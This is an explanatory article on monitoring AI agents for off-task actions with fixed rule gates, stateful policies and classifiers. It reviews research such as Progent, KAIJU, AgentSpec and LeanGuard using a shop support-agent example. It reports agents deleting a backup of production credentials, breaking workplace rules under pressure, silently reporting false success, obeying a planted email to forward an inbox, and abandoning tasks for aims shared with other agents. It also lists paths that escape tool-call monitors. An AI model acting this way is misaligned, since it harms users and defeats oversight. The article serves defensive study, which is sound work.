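# Detecting off-task AI agent behaviour with fixed rules and conventional classifiers

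## What off-task behaviour is and how a monitor can see it

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools in a loop. It reads files, runs commands, sends messages or moves money, then takes in the result and goes on to the next step, often for a long time and without a person approving each action. Sometimes an agent does something other than its task, such as opening records the task does not need, using a tool nobody meant it to use, or pursuing a side goal. A monitor is separate software that checks the agent's actions to catch this behaviour. Many monitors are themselves language models, but monitors can also use two older, simpler methods: rules that a person writes before the agent starts, and small statistical models that engineers train on records of past work. How well these simpler methods can work is disputed.

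### How an agent works

For example, an online shop's AI support agent might have to resolve a customer's ticket about order 4812. It has four tools: `read_order` looks up an order, `issue_refund` refunds money, `send_email` emails a customer, and `export_customers` saves the shop's customer list to a file.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle that OpenAI's coding agent goes through, and the support agent would go through the same one. A program around the model, called the harness, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a description of each tool and the user's request. The model then produces either a final message, which ends the turn, or a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and its arguments, such as `issue_refund` with order number 4812 and an amount of 30 dollars. The harness executes the call, adds the result to the end of the prompt and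 queries the model again. One request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. The whole sequence of steps on one task is called a run, or a "trajectory" in many papers.

The model never accesses the shop's database directly. It writes text requesting a call, and ordinary code carries out the call. Other code can therefore intervene between the request and its execution.

### Where a detector can sit

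The earliest thing a monitor can check is the text that goes into the prompt. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, calls checks on the user's request and on whatever the agent retrieves "input guardrails". These checks can find a suspicious instruction but not a bad action, because the agent has not acted yet. Some requests that look harmless still lead to bad actions.

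Next, a monitor can check the tool call before it executes. For the support agent, this check receives `issue_refund`, an order number and an amount before any money has moved. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), another survey, treats this check as critical for high-impact tools. It also says that screening input and output text may be enough for a chatbot but is not enough for an agent, because the check has to cover the tool's arguments, the state of the run and the downstream effects.

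However, a check on tool calls covers only what passes through it. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 paths by which an agent's output can affect the world, including network connections that a script opens for itself and background processes that outlive the call that started them. It also identifies which paths a control could check from each of eight positions. Five of the 15 can be checked only from the operating system's kernel. A control there can observe nearly everything, but its records contain no message content and include processes unrelated to the agent. Most of these findings come from analysing designs, and the test workload exercised only four of the 15 paths.

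A detector that monitors system and network activity can catch behaviour that the agent's own log misses. When an agent runs a helper script, for example, the log shows only the command, not the files the script reads or the hosts it contacts. In *AgentSpy*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) recorded the system calls (the requests a program makes to the operating system) and network traffic of an agent and every process it started. They ran 77 tasks three times each with three models. Among the tasks whose three runs all passed their tests, 18% of cases included activity unrelated to the task, which a check on the result alone would have missed.

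Low-level records are hard to interpret, though. *AgentSight* (2025) gives the example of an agent told to "find and fix the bug in the authentication module", whose work is recorded as a long series of file reads, compiler runs and test runs. A person or a program has to decide whether those actions serve the instruction.

The last place a monitor can check is the finished run. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) describes a monitor that judges the whole run just before the reply reaches the user, partly because checking after every call would add a noticeable delay. A monitor at this point has the most context, but it runs too late to prevent some actions, such as issuing a refund.

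### Off-task, harmful and merely unsuccessful

A task boundary is a written statement, fixed before the run, of the tools, arguments, data and destinations that a task permits. For the ticket, the boundary might permit the agent only to look up and refund order 4812 and email its buyer. An action is off-task if it does not serve the assigned task or if the task does not permit it, whether or not it does harm. *ScopeJudge* (2026) disputes that such a boundary can be set in advance, arguing that a fixed policy cannot list the scope of a request its writers have not seen, because part of that scope depends on what the user meant.

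Whether an action is off-task is separate from whether it does harm. A support agent that looks up a stranger's order for no reason and then carries on with its work has gone off task but harmed nobody. Refunding a customer who lied about a broken parcel costs the shop money, but the agent is still doing what the ticket called for. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, use a narrower definition that counts an unauthorised action only if it changes something or reads from a predefined list of sensitive locations. Under that definition, looking up the stranger's order would count only if order records were on the list.

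Honest failure is also different from off-task behaviour. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) contains 30 security-testing tasks whose goal no agent can reach within the rules. In one of them, the agent must check whether an ordinary helpdesk account can read a restricted ticket, and it must not change any ticket's owner. An agent that tries to read the ticket, is refused and stops has failed but stayed on task. An agent that changes the owner has gone off task. It may still fail to get the answer, so a failed task doesn't show that the agent followed the rules. A language-model judge found 331 violations that an automatic check of the agents' answers had missed.

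### Why agents leave their tasks

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes the permission system in the company's coding agent, gives four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action: it is overeager, it misjudges what the action will affect, it follows injected instructions, or it pursues a goal of its own. Research from 2026 points to impossible tasks as another cause.

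Injected instructions are text that someone has planted in a file, a web page or a tool's output and that the model treats as an order. Sometimes an outsider can just ask the agent directly. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), agents complied with most requests from people who did not own them, and disclosed 124 email records in the process.

Overeagerness involves no outsider. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) distinguishes it from scheming and sabotage because the agent is working towards the user's goal but goes further than a reasonable user would expect. Qu and colleagues casually asked four coding agents to tidy a folder of five files. Three deleted the rubbish and also a backup that held the only copy of some production credentials. Anthropic considers such actions tricky to catch because they involve no hostile reasoning and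 look like ordinary problem-solving.

The measured rate of off-task behaviour depends heavily on the test scenarios and the prompt. *SNARE* (2026) reports overeager behaviour in 19.51% of 10,000 runs on benign tasks, but its method steers towards the scenarios that provoke the behaviour most often, so the figure does not estimate the rate in everyday use. Qu and colleagues found that Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, overstepped in 17.1% of runs when the prompt did not state what the user had authorised, and in none of the paired runs when it did.

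An agent given an infeasible task can either stop and report the problem or break a rule to finish. In *Unfinished-Bench*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) ran 12 open models through 97 office scenarios in which the agent could not both reach the goal and follow a workplace rule. The models broke the rule in 32.2% of runs when it appeared in an internal document, and in 43.6% when the harness also pressed the agent to keep going until the job was complete. In 98.3% of the violations under pressure, the agent had been shown the rule before it first used a work tool, so ignorance of the rule does not explain them. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) describes a gradual process in which agents break a rule only after evidence accumulates that the task is impossible. Without cues of urgency, the same deadlock ended in a reasoned refusal. Behaviour also varies widely between models.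 In the dead-end tasks of Caldwell and colleagues, the share of runs that stayed in scope was 34.4% for one model and 86.7% for another.

Shortcuts are easier to detect when the task is impossible. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) notes that any reported success on a task with no valid solution is a sign of a shortcut.

On side aims, Anthropic wrote that it did not see models pursuing goals of their own in practice. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes something close to this. Agents persisted on evaluation tasks that seemed impossible, and some dropped their own task for an aim they shared with other agents. A security alert about unusual API calls (requests from one program to another) led to the investigation that uncovered this behaviour.

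A detector that judges actions often does not need to know their cause. Anthropic's response to all four of the causes it lists is to block the action.

### Three families of detector

A rule gate is fixed code that allows or blocks a tool call before it executes. The simplest kind checks the call against a list. An allowlist permits only the calls on it, so a forgotten entry blocks legitimate work, whereas a denylist blocks only the calls on it, so a forgotten entry lets a bad action through. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026) describes AgentSpec, a small language for writing richer rules, each with a trigger, a condition and a response. In every case a person writes the rule before the run, and the gate makes the same decision for the same call in the same circumstances.

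A conventional classifier is a statistical model, much smaller than a language model, that scores an action or a run. It may be a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and turns the sum into a probability, or a tree ensemble, which combines the outputs of many small decision trees. Engineers choose the features, such as the number of calls in the run, which tool followed which, or the size of the refund, and training on past runs sets the weights. Pro2Guard, another system that *Sovereign Agentic Loops* covers, takes a similar approach. It models an agent's behaviour as a Markov chain, which is essentially a table of the probabilities of moving from each state to the next, and calculates how likely the run is to reach an unsafe state, so it can give a warning before anything has gone wrong.

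A language-model monitor is a language model that judges whether another agent's action or run is acceptable. Anthropic's auto mode contains one, somewhat confusingly called the "transcript classifier". It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls and gives a quick yes or no. If the answer is to block, it reviews the case again with written reasoning. Its prompt contains more than twenty default block rules, which are fixed in advance, but its ability to apply them to a case comes from training. Before the monitor runs, a fixed allowlist lets through tools that cannot change anything, such as file search.

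"Learned" therefore covers both of the last two families. A logistic regression with thirty weights and a language model with billions are both learned, but they differ greatly in price, speed and the kinds of input they can process.

### Blocking, alarms and how to score a detector

A detector can block an action or raise an alarm about it. Computer security has long made this distinction between intrusion detection systems, which report suspicious traffic, and intrusion prevention systems, which sit in the traffic's path and can drop it. Blocking has to happen before the action executes, so the detector must be fast, and each false positive interrupts legitimate work. An alarm can come later, and a false positive takes up a reviewer's time. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* bases the need for controls on an action's stakes and reversibility, and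 counts payments and outgoing messages as irreversible. By that standard, `issue_refund` and `send_email` need a check before they run, and an alarm is probably enough for `read_order`.

Blocking a call does not have to end the run. In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent receives the refusal as the result of its call and can try another approach. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a person takes over approvals after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

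Two of the four measures that recur in this field are the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. The detection rate, also called recall or the true positive rate, is the share of off-task cases that a detector flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of legitimate cases that it flags. Anthropic's full system detected 83% of 52 real overeager actions and had a false-alarm rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls from the company's own staff. The quick first stage alone detected about 93% but had a false-alarm rate of 8.5%. The two rates usually rise and fall together, so a detection rate means very little without its false-alarm rate. The 83% is also a rough estimate because it is based on only 52 cases.

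Precision is the share of flagged cases that are off-task, and it depends on how rare off-task cases are. Suppose one call in a thousand is off-task. Among 100,000 calls, 100 are then off-task, and a detector with Anthropic's rates flags 83 of them. It also flags about 400 of the other 99,900. Precision is therefore 83 out of 483, so roughly one in six flagged calls is off-task.

AUROC applies to detectors that give a score instead of a verdict. It is the chance that a random bad case scores above a random good one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. If two bad runs score 0.9 and 0.4 and three good runs score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, there are six pairs of one bad and one good run. The bad run scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 0.83. AUROC is useful for comparing detectors because it doesn't require choosing a threshold. For the same reason, a detector can have a high AUROC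 and still raise too many false alarms at any threshold a company would accept.

### Four ways to leave the ticket

Back at the shop, the support agent is working on the ticket about order 4812. Here are four things it might do that the task does not permit:

- **A.** It exports the customer list.
- **B.** It refunds a different order.
- **C.** It refunds order 4812 twice.
- **D.** It emails the right customer and presses them to drop a complaint.

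All four use tools the agent actually has, but different detectors catch different ones. A and B are visible in a single call, C is visible only when a call is compared with an earlier one, and D is visible only in the wording of an email.

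## The case for fixed rules on each action

Exporting the customer list (action A) and refunding a different order (action B) each show up in a single tool call, so a few lines of ordinary code can stop both before any data or money moves. Supporters of rule gates want to enforce the task boundary at the tool call, in code outside the model. Such code gives the same result for the same call every time, an auditor can read and test it, and no argument from the agent or anyone else can change its result.

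Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *AGENTAO*, treat the model as unreliable rather than malicious, because it may misunderstand a policy or follow text that someone planted in a document. They therefore do not count natural-language instructions as a security boundary. Their software, which runs an agent inside a host application, instead puts every tool call through permission code.

### Origins in computer security

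The idea of checking each action against fixed rules is more than fifty years old. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) examined how the US Air Force could safely let people with different security clearances share one computer. Physical security kept outsiders away, but it did not protect against a legitimate user, who could write and run any program. Anderson proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, another program or a device against a list of what its user may do. An AI agent is in much the same position as that user, because it has real access and nobody can be sure how it will use that access.

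Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism: users must not be able to tamper with it, the system must invoke it every time, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Size alone ruled out one commercial operating system of the day, which had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions. A language model with billions of weights is a far worse candidate. Anderson also rejected trial attacks as a substitute for analysis, because the system's security is still unknown when testers fail to break in. The same is true of a model that has behaved well in every test so far.

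Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), set out eight design principles, two of which recur throughout the work on agents. Least privilege means every program and user should have only the privileges needed for the job. Complete mediation means the system should check every access to every object. In one of their examples, an airline lets a reservation clerk book and cancel seats but not print the list of passengers. Action A is the same forbidden act, with a support agent in place of the clerk and customers in place of the passengers.

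Toyoda and colleagues listed many paths around a tool-call gate, so complete mediation is the harder of the two to achieve for an agent. The case for rule gates therefore assumes that engineers have closed or separately guarded those paths.

### What a gate does with a tool call

*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) defines a gate as a function that takes the tool's name, its arguments and the current state of the database, and returns either "allow" or "reject".

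Suppose the support agent proposes calling `issue_refund` for $30 on order 4812. The harness holds the call and passes it to the gate. The gate checks that the task permits `issue_refund`, then that the order number and amount meet that tool's conditions. It may also look up what the buyer paid. If every check passes, the harness executes the call unchanged. If any check fails, the harness doesn't run the tool and gives the agent the reason for the refusal in place of the result, so the agent can replan. The gate doesn't change the database or call a model.

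The facts that the gate relies on must not come from the agent. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026), a system that turns written policies into gates, fills the gate's store of facts only from tool results and the user's messages. If a planted instruction leads the agent to write that the customer has approved a transfer, the store and the gate's decision do not change.

### Three ways to write the rules

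The most compact design comes from Guerin and Guerin (2026), in *KAIJU*. Their gate executes a tool call only if three conditions hold:

```
t ∈ S
I(t, p) ≤ min(σ, c)
C(t, p, u) = allow
```

Here *t* is the tool, *p* is its arguments and *u* is the user the agent works for. The other symbols are permissions and ratings, each set by someone other than the model.

| Symbol | Meaning | Who sets it |
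|---|---|---|
| S | Scope: the allowlist of tools | The deployment's policy |
| I(t, p) | Impact of this call: 0 for reading, 1 for writing, 2 for deleting | The tool's author |
| σ | Intent: the highest impact this task may have | Whoever starts the task |
| c | An optional lower ceiling for one tool | The deployment's policy |
| C(t, p, u) | Clearance: a yes or no from a separate service that knows the resource | Whoever runs that service |

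The gate runs the fastest checks first: a lookup in a list, then a comparison of whole numbers, and only then a request over the network. If a user asks the agent to delete a file in a task with intent 1, the gate refuses without contacting the clearance service, because the deletion's impact of 2 exceeds the intent. Since authority is split across the checks, one bad setting does not allow every action. When Guerin and Guerin compared their system with a standard agent on 40 queries, they measured speed and completion but not how many bad calls the gate stopped, so the argument for the design rests mainly on its logic.

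In *AGENTSPEC*, Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) introduce the AgentSpec language, in which each rule has a trigger, a condition (or predicate) and a response (or enforcement action). In their main example, the trigger is a bank transfer, the condition is true if the recipient is not a family member, and the response is to ask the user. A rule can also stop the agent, run a preset action or have the language model re-examine its own plan. The last option returns the decision to a model, so a strict supporter of fixed rules would leave it out.

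With hand-written rules, AgentSpec stopped over 90% of unsafe code executions. In tests with a simulated household robot, it prevented every hazardous action, but success on safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%. Checking one condition in a rule took one to three milliseconds, in runs of roughly 10 to 25 seconds. However, Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from descriptions of the dangers in the test set, so the results show how well rules handle dangers already described. The rules for code also flagged harmless programs. Of the 333 programs flagged across all risk categories, human inspectors let 58 run.

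*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a third format, which attaches rules to individual tools. Each rule allows or forbids calls to one tool if the arguments meet certain conditions, such as an exact value, a maximum or a text pattern. Forbidding rules take precedence, and the gate blocks any call that no rule allows. In the running example, a user asks an agent to carry out an emailed to-do list, which includes summarising recent messages and posting the summary on Slack. The policy lets the agent read the 20 latest emails and send Slack messages only to `alice`. One of the emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. The agent proposes a `send_email` call, which no rule allows, so the gate blocks it and returns an error with an instruction to continue the user's task. The gate then allows the Slack message.

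Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two benchmarks that plant instructions in the data an agent reads. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, the figures were 70.3% and 3.9%. On both benchmarks, the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks with Progent as without it. A simpler defence, which removed whole tools without checking their arguments, let more attacks through than Progent and reduced task completion more. A language model drafted the policy for each task and fixed code enforced it, so these results are for a hybrid system.

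In a less favourable independent test, Yu and colleagues ran Progent on AgentDojo's banking tasks with a different model. The attack success rate fell from 46.5% to 5.6%, but success on ordinary tasks also fell, from 79.2% to 62.5%.

The designs also differ in what they tell the agent after a refusal. Progent gives the reason so that the agent can adjust. KAIJU reports only that the step failed, because Guerin and Guerin worry that reasons would help a manipulated model learn what the rules allow. Hiding the reason makes most sense against an adversary, while an agent that has merely misread the refund policy probably does better if it learns what was wrong.

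### Rules for order 4812

In a simplified version of Progent's notation, the boundary for the support ticket might be:

```
allow read_order    when order == 4812
allow issue_refund  when order == 4812 and amount <= price_paid
allow send_email    when to == buyer_address
reject everything else
```

The harness fills in the order number from the ticket, and the price and address from the shop's database. When the agent calls `export_customers` (action A), the gate rejects the call because it has no rule for that tool, even if nobody foresaw that an agent might try to export the customer list.

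For action B, the agent calls `issue_refund` with order 4790. The condition on the order number fails, and the agent gets a message that it may refund only order 4812. An allowlist of tool names alone would have allowed the refund, because the tool is on the list.

Under KAIJU, action A fails the first condition because `export_customers` is not in S. Action B, a refund, is in scope and counts as an ordinary write, so it meets the first two conditions if the task has intent 1. Only the clearance service, which receives the order number, can then reject it. If the shop has not given that service any information about tickets, B succeeds.

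A second refund of order 4812 would meet every condition above, since these rules have no memory of earlier calls.

### Failing open and failing closed

Gates have bugs, and the services they depend on go down. When this happens, a gate fails open if the call goes ahead and fails closed if the call is blocked. KAIJU's gate fails closed, refusing the call if the clearance service does not answer. Reddy and colleagues had their gates fail open in their experiment so that a crash would not block legitimate work. Failing open is probably tolerable for `read_order`, but a shop would want the gate on `issue_refund` to fail closed, because a delayed refund is much easier to fix than a wrong one.

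People face the same choice when they write the rules. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended basing access on permission rather than exclusion, in effect using an allowlist rather than a denylist, because someone who is wrongly refused access will complain, while a gap in a denylist may go unnoticed in normal use.

Yu and colleagues point out that missing information has a similar effect. Suppose the shop's policy is to refund only orders that have been delivered. One version of the rule allows a refund only if the status is "delivered", and another forbids a refund if the status is "in transit". If the status field is empty, the first version blocks the refund and the second allows it, though the two otherwise look equivalent. The researchers therefore prefer the first form in their system for anything that requires confirmation or authorisation.

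### A test on airline bookings

Reddy and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on how gates affect an agent's work. They used τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers under a company's written policy. In its airline section, the tools carry out any well-formed request. The cancellation tool, for example, checks that a reservation exists and then cancels it, even if the policy forbids cancelling that kind of ticket. The database is now wrong, but no error appears and the agent may report success. When the agent ran on gpt-4o-mini, a small and inexpensive model, 78% of its failures were silent in this way.

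Reddy and colleagues wrote four gates. One blocks cancellations that the policy rules out, and the others cover baggage changes, changes to the number of passengers, and writes to a record that the agent has not yet read. Over 50 tasks with five attempts each, the gates raised success from 29.6% to 42.0%. The 95% confidence interval for the gain is wide, at 4.0 to 21.2 points, but a second experiment with 15 new attempts per task gave almost the same result, with success rising from 30.8% to 43.1%. The gates also made the agent more consistent, raising the share of tasks it completed on all five attempts from 8% to 26%.

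Success can rise because the gate refuses a wrong booking before it is made, and the agent gets an error and another chance. The gains fit this explanation. In the 26 tasks where a gate fired at least once, success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. In the other 24, it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be chance. In one task, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation the policy forbids. Gated agents handled it correctly in 16 of 16 attempts and ungated agents in at most one of 16, because the gate checks the booking record rather than the customer's claims.

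The gates differed greatly in quality. Reddy and colleagues compared each blocked call with the correct solution to the task, and included a fifth gate they had left out of the main experiment.

| Gate | Times it fired | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation eligibility | 161 | 100% |
| Read before writing | 90 | 78% |
| Baggage allowance | 42 | 5% |
| Basic economy (not in the main set) | 18 | 83% |
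| Passenger count | 9 | 100% |

The baggage gate blocked 40 correct calls and two wrong ones. Like the cancellation gate, it was deterministic, so it repeated the same mistake consistently. Removing the cancellation gate from the set of five lowered success by 2 points, but removing any one of the others raised it by 3 to 6, which shows that a gate can block real violations and still not help the agent finish its work.

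On a newer and stronger model, gpt-5.2, the gates raised success from 61.2% to 71.6%. This is weaker evidence than the result for gpt-4o-mini, because the confidence interval for the gain starts at 0.4 points and nobody has repeated the experiment. Gates fired in 43 of the 250 runs, so the stronger model still attempted forbidden writes. Success fell on three of the tasks in which gates fired.

Two further experiments tested gates in settings where they should make no difference. In the retail section of τ²-bench, the tools already enforce many of the policy's conditions. For example, trying to cancel a shipped order returns an error and changes nothing, so a gate with the same condition only repeats the tool's check. With gates, the success rate over eight retail tasks fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, a drop small enough to be noise and mostly due to a bug in a gate. On the Berkeley Function Calling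 Leaderboard, which tests whether models call functions correctly, a gate that checked whether the called function existed never fired in 200 cases.

A gate helps only where the tool would otherwise carry out the forbidden action. If the shop's `issue_refund` already rejected any order not on the open ticket, the gate's rule against action B would be redundant. Reddy and colleagues accept this and suggest putting the rule inside the tool where possible. A reference monitor can also be inside the tool, provided the check always runs.

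However, a set of tools can enforce some of a policy's rules and not others. Yu and colleagues also tested the retail section and found that 30.8% of the agent's state-changing calls broke a policy clause, according to their checker. Their gate reduced this to 6.9%. The retail policy includes clauses on identifying the customer and getting the customer's agreement. A tool can check the database to see whether an order has shipped, but it usually can't check whether the customer agreed.

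### Do rules make agents less useful?

Rules strict enough to stop bad actions do not necessarily stop good ones or make an agent less capable. In Yu and colleagues' experiments on the airline tasks, the agent without gates made 353 state-changing calls, of which 119 complied with the policy. With their own gates, it made 116, of which 113 complied. The gates reduced the share of these calls that broke the policy from 66.3% to 2.6%, while the number of compliant calls barely changed. (Under a looser reading of when a customer has confirmed a change, the starting figure is 36.8%.) The agent also became more reliable over repeated attempts.

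The results were more mixed with a second model, Llama-3.3-70B. Compliant calls fell from 54 to 26, but task success still rose significantly.

When rules do block legitimate actions, the rule itself is often wrong. One rule that Yu and colleagues extracted from a policy required the agent to authenticate the customer before using any tool, including the two tools that perform authentication, so the agent could never have used any tool. Another, meant to ensure that a bill was overdue before the agent requested payment, was reversed and would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests in successful runs. Both errors are easy to find before deployment by checking the rules against the list of tools or replaying old runs, which is part of the case for using rules.

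A rule can block legitimate work even when it does exactly what its writer intended. On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, one of Yu and colleagues' rules checked for an argument that the tools didn't have, so it never triggered, and 15 of 105 attacks succeeded through a tool call. They replaced it with a stricter rule that permitted only recipients the user had named. No attack then succeeded that way, but the success rate on ordinary tasks fell from 57.1% to 14.3%. Many legitimate Slack tasks involve contacting people whose names the agent finds by reading messages, and the rule blocked those recipients along with any an attacker had supplied.

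The evidence that gates can improve an agent's work is real but narrow. The clear gains in task success come from one set of airline tasks, where the policy was explicit, the tools did not enforce it, and code could identify most violations from the arguments and the records. Reddy and colleagues tested their gates on the same tasks throughout and did not check how much a firmer prompt would have achieved. They looked for a second benchmark with the same properties but found none. AgentDojo and ASB measure resistance to planted instructions, whereas an agent that oversteps while trying too hard to complete its task may propose calls that look much more like legitimate work.

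## Rules that take account of earlier actions

When the support agent refunds order 4812 a second time (action C), the second call is identical to the first, so a gate that checks each call on its own can't allow the first and block the second.

A rule that checks each action separately will miss harm that comes from a combination of permitted steps. For example, a task may involve reading a confidential file or posting a report to an outside website, but an agent that does one and then the other can leak the file. To catch this, a rule needs some record of the run so far, though it can still be fixed code.

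### Three kinds of memory

The smallest useful memory is a state machine, which is always in one of a few states and changes state when certain events occur. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) gives a two-state example for the rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The machine starts in the state "no file read", where the program may do anything. The first file read moves it permanently to "file read", where the program may do anything except send. The monitor stores only the current state, however long the run gets.

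A counter can express limits. In the simplified notation for the support ticket, one extra condition catches action C:

```
allow issue_refund  when order == 4812
                    and amount <= price_paid
                    and earlier_refunds(4812) == 0
```

Here `earlier_refunds` is the number of refunds of that order that the gate has already let through. Suppose the buyer paid $30:

| Step | Proposed call | Earlier refunds | Decision |
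|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `read_order`, order 4812 | 0 | Allow |
| 2 | `issue_refund`, order 4812, $30 | 0 | Allow |
| 3 | `send_email`, to the buyer | 1 | Allow |
| 4 | `issue_refund`, order 4812, $30 | 1 | Block |

A shop that gives partial refunds would want a running total instead, with a rule that past refunds plus the new one cannot exceed the price. Refunds of $10 and $20 would then pass, but a second refund of $30 would not. Dogwood, a policy language for agents from Amazon Web Services (AWS), has operators for both counts and totals over a time window, according to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026).

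For action C, the shop's database might already do this job. If every refund immediately updates the order's record, an ordinary gate that looks up the record will catch the second refund without memory of its own. But the database probably doesn't record which confidential files the agent has read or where it copied them.

That calls for a third kind of memory, a label that follows data from one step to the next. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, describe an agent that may read a company's inventory, `servers.csv`, and may upload status reports to an outside site, but must not upload the inventory. A simplified version of their rule is:

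```
at the start     label(servers.csv) = sensitive
                 label(any other file) = public
on copy(a, b)    label(b) = label(a)
on upload(f)     allow only if label(f) == public
```

| Step | Action | Label of `report.txt` afterwards | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Upload `report.txt` | Public | Allow |
| 2 | Copy `servers.csv` over `report.txt` | Sensitive | Allow |
| 3 | Upload `report.txt` | Sensitive | Block |

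Steps 1 and 3 are the same command, and only the label distinguishes them. Copying the inventory through a chain of temporary files first would not change the result, because each copy keeps the label. Sistla and colleagues argue that without labels, a rule over past calls has to reconstruct the data's path, which it can do only for a fixed number of copies.

### What a watching monitor can enforce

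Some monitors observe a run step by step and can only stop it. They have no information about what the program will do later or would have done in other circumstances. Schneider proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties, which are rules whose every violation shows at some finite point in the run.

A monitor has to decide based on the steps so far. If a run breaks a rule but no finite part of the run proves the breach, the monitor can never justifiably step in. The monitor also can't allow a bad beginning just because later steps might correct it, since the run might end there.

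The rules "no message after a file read" and "at most one refund per order" both belong to this class, because a violation is detectable as soon as the program tries to send the message or issue a second refund. Basin et al. (2012) also include history-based access control, where permission depends on past actions.

A guarantee that customers who pay will get their service does not qualify, and neither does a rule that the support agent must eventually refund everyone who is owed money. However long the agent has put off a refund, it could still issue the money at the next step, so no finite record proves that the agent has broken the rule. A gate that can stop wrong refunds still can't make the agent issue the right ones.

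Only safety properties can be enforced by stopping the agent, but some safety properties can't be enforced this way. "Refund within one hour" has a clear point of violation, but the hour still runs out if the agent is stopped. Schneider notes that such a limit would be enforceable if it were measured in execution steps instead of seconds.

Data flow is harder to check. The inventory influenced an outgoing report only if a different inventory would have led to a different report, and a monitor can't determine that from a single run. It therefore has to enforce a stricter rule, such as "no file with a sensitive label may be sent out", which also blocks some harmless uploads.

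### Permitted sequences and conditions on the past

Instead of listing forbidden histories, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, describe the permitted ones. Their gate allows a call only if the run so far, with that call added, is still a valid beginning of a permitted sequence. For the support ticket, the sequence might be:

```
read_order* . issue_refund . send_email
```

The star means "any number of times" and the dot means "then". No sequence on the list continues with a second refund after the first, so the gate blocks action C without needing a counter.

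A Sapien policy can also use information the agent has retrieved. If a user asks an agent to return money to whoever sent it last week, a rule written beforehand can't name the recipient. The policy can instead require the agent to list the transactions first, then allow it to send money only to a sender and in an amount that appear in the list.

A language model drafts each of these policies for a single task, using the user's request and the tools' documentation, before the agent reads any outside data. Code makes the checks during the run, except that some policies use a language model to answer a narrow question, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document.

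To test the policies, Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent and could get past every language-model check. They then looked for any permitted sequence of actions that would achieve the attacker's goal. Depending on the model that wrote them, the policies ruled out 93–95% of 949 attacks on AgentDojo, compared with 83–87% for a simple allowlist of tools. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks where the attacks mostly misuse tools that the task needs, the policies ruled out 62–85% of attacks and the allowlist ruled out 22–35%. With the policies in place, agents completed one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks than without them.

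However, the comparison doesn't isolate the value of memory, because the allowlists checked only tool names, while Sapien's policies also restricted arguments. Progent restricts arguments without any record of earlier calls. On each benchmark, over 80% of the attacks that remained possible depended on the meaning of text, as action D does.

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) expresses rules as conditions on past events, using three operators: PREVIOUS (the condition held at the last relevant event), ONCE (a matching event happened at some earlier time) and SINCE (a condition has held continuously since some event). A rule can limit these operators to events about one order or customer. For example, "Refund an order only if the agent has read it before and has not refunded it before" uses ONCE for both conditions and would block action C.

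LeanGuard's distinctive feature is a proof that its gate's decisions match the definitions of its policies for every possible history. Sankar and colleagues wrote the gate in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs, and wrote the policy definitions separately in a logic for statements about time. The proof rules out a large class of bugs in the gate's code, but it doesn't show that the rules are the right ones.

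The LeanGuard evaluation tested five Qwen models, with 0.8 billion to 27 billion parameters, on 278 customer-service tasks from τ²-bench. Without LeanGuard, the agents made at least 33 database-changing calls that its policy forbids, in 28 of 1,390 runs. With it, they made none. Task success was 72.7% without LeanGuard and 70.9% when its refusals included explanations, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.21). When the refusals had no explanation, success fell to 68.9%, which is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.007).

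The count of zero follows from the design, because the same policy defined the forbidden calls and blocked them. A language-model judge provided a less circular measure by comparing the agents' calls with the benchmark's full written policy. It flagged 9.7% of runs without LeanGuard and 6.5% of runs with LeanGuard and explanations. However, the judge was one of the tested models and made some mistakes.

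LeanGuard stopped 1,702 calls, 411 of them because they came at the wrong point in the run. In most of these, the agent had not yet identified the customer or read the record. But 164 of the 411 broke no rules other than two that were stricter than the benchmark's own policy.

### Following data across agents and through the shell

A list of past calls shows what happened earlier, but not which earlier events influenced the current one. This matters most when several agents work at once, because adjacent events in the log may be unrelated. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor called FORGE that builds a graph instead. Each message, tool call and tool result is a point in the graph, linked to every later event that may depend on it, including events in other agents.

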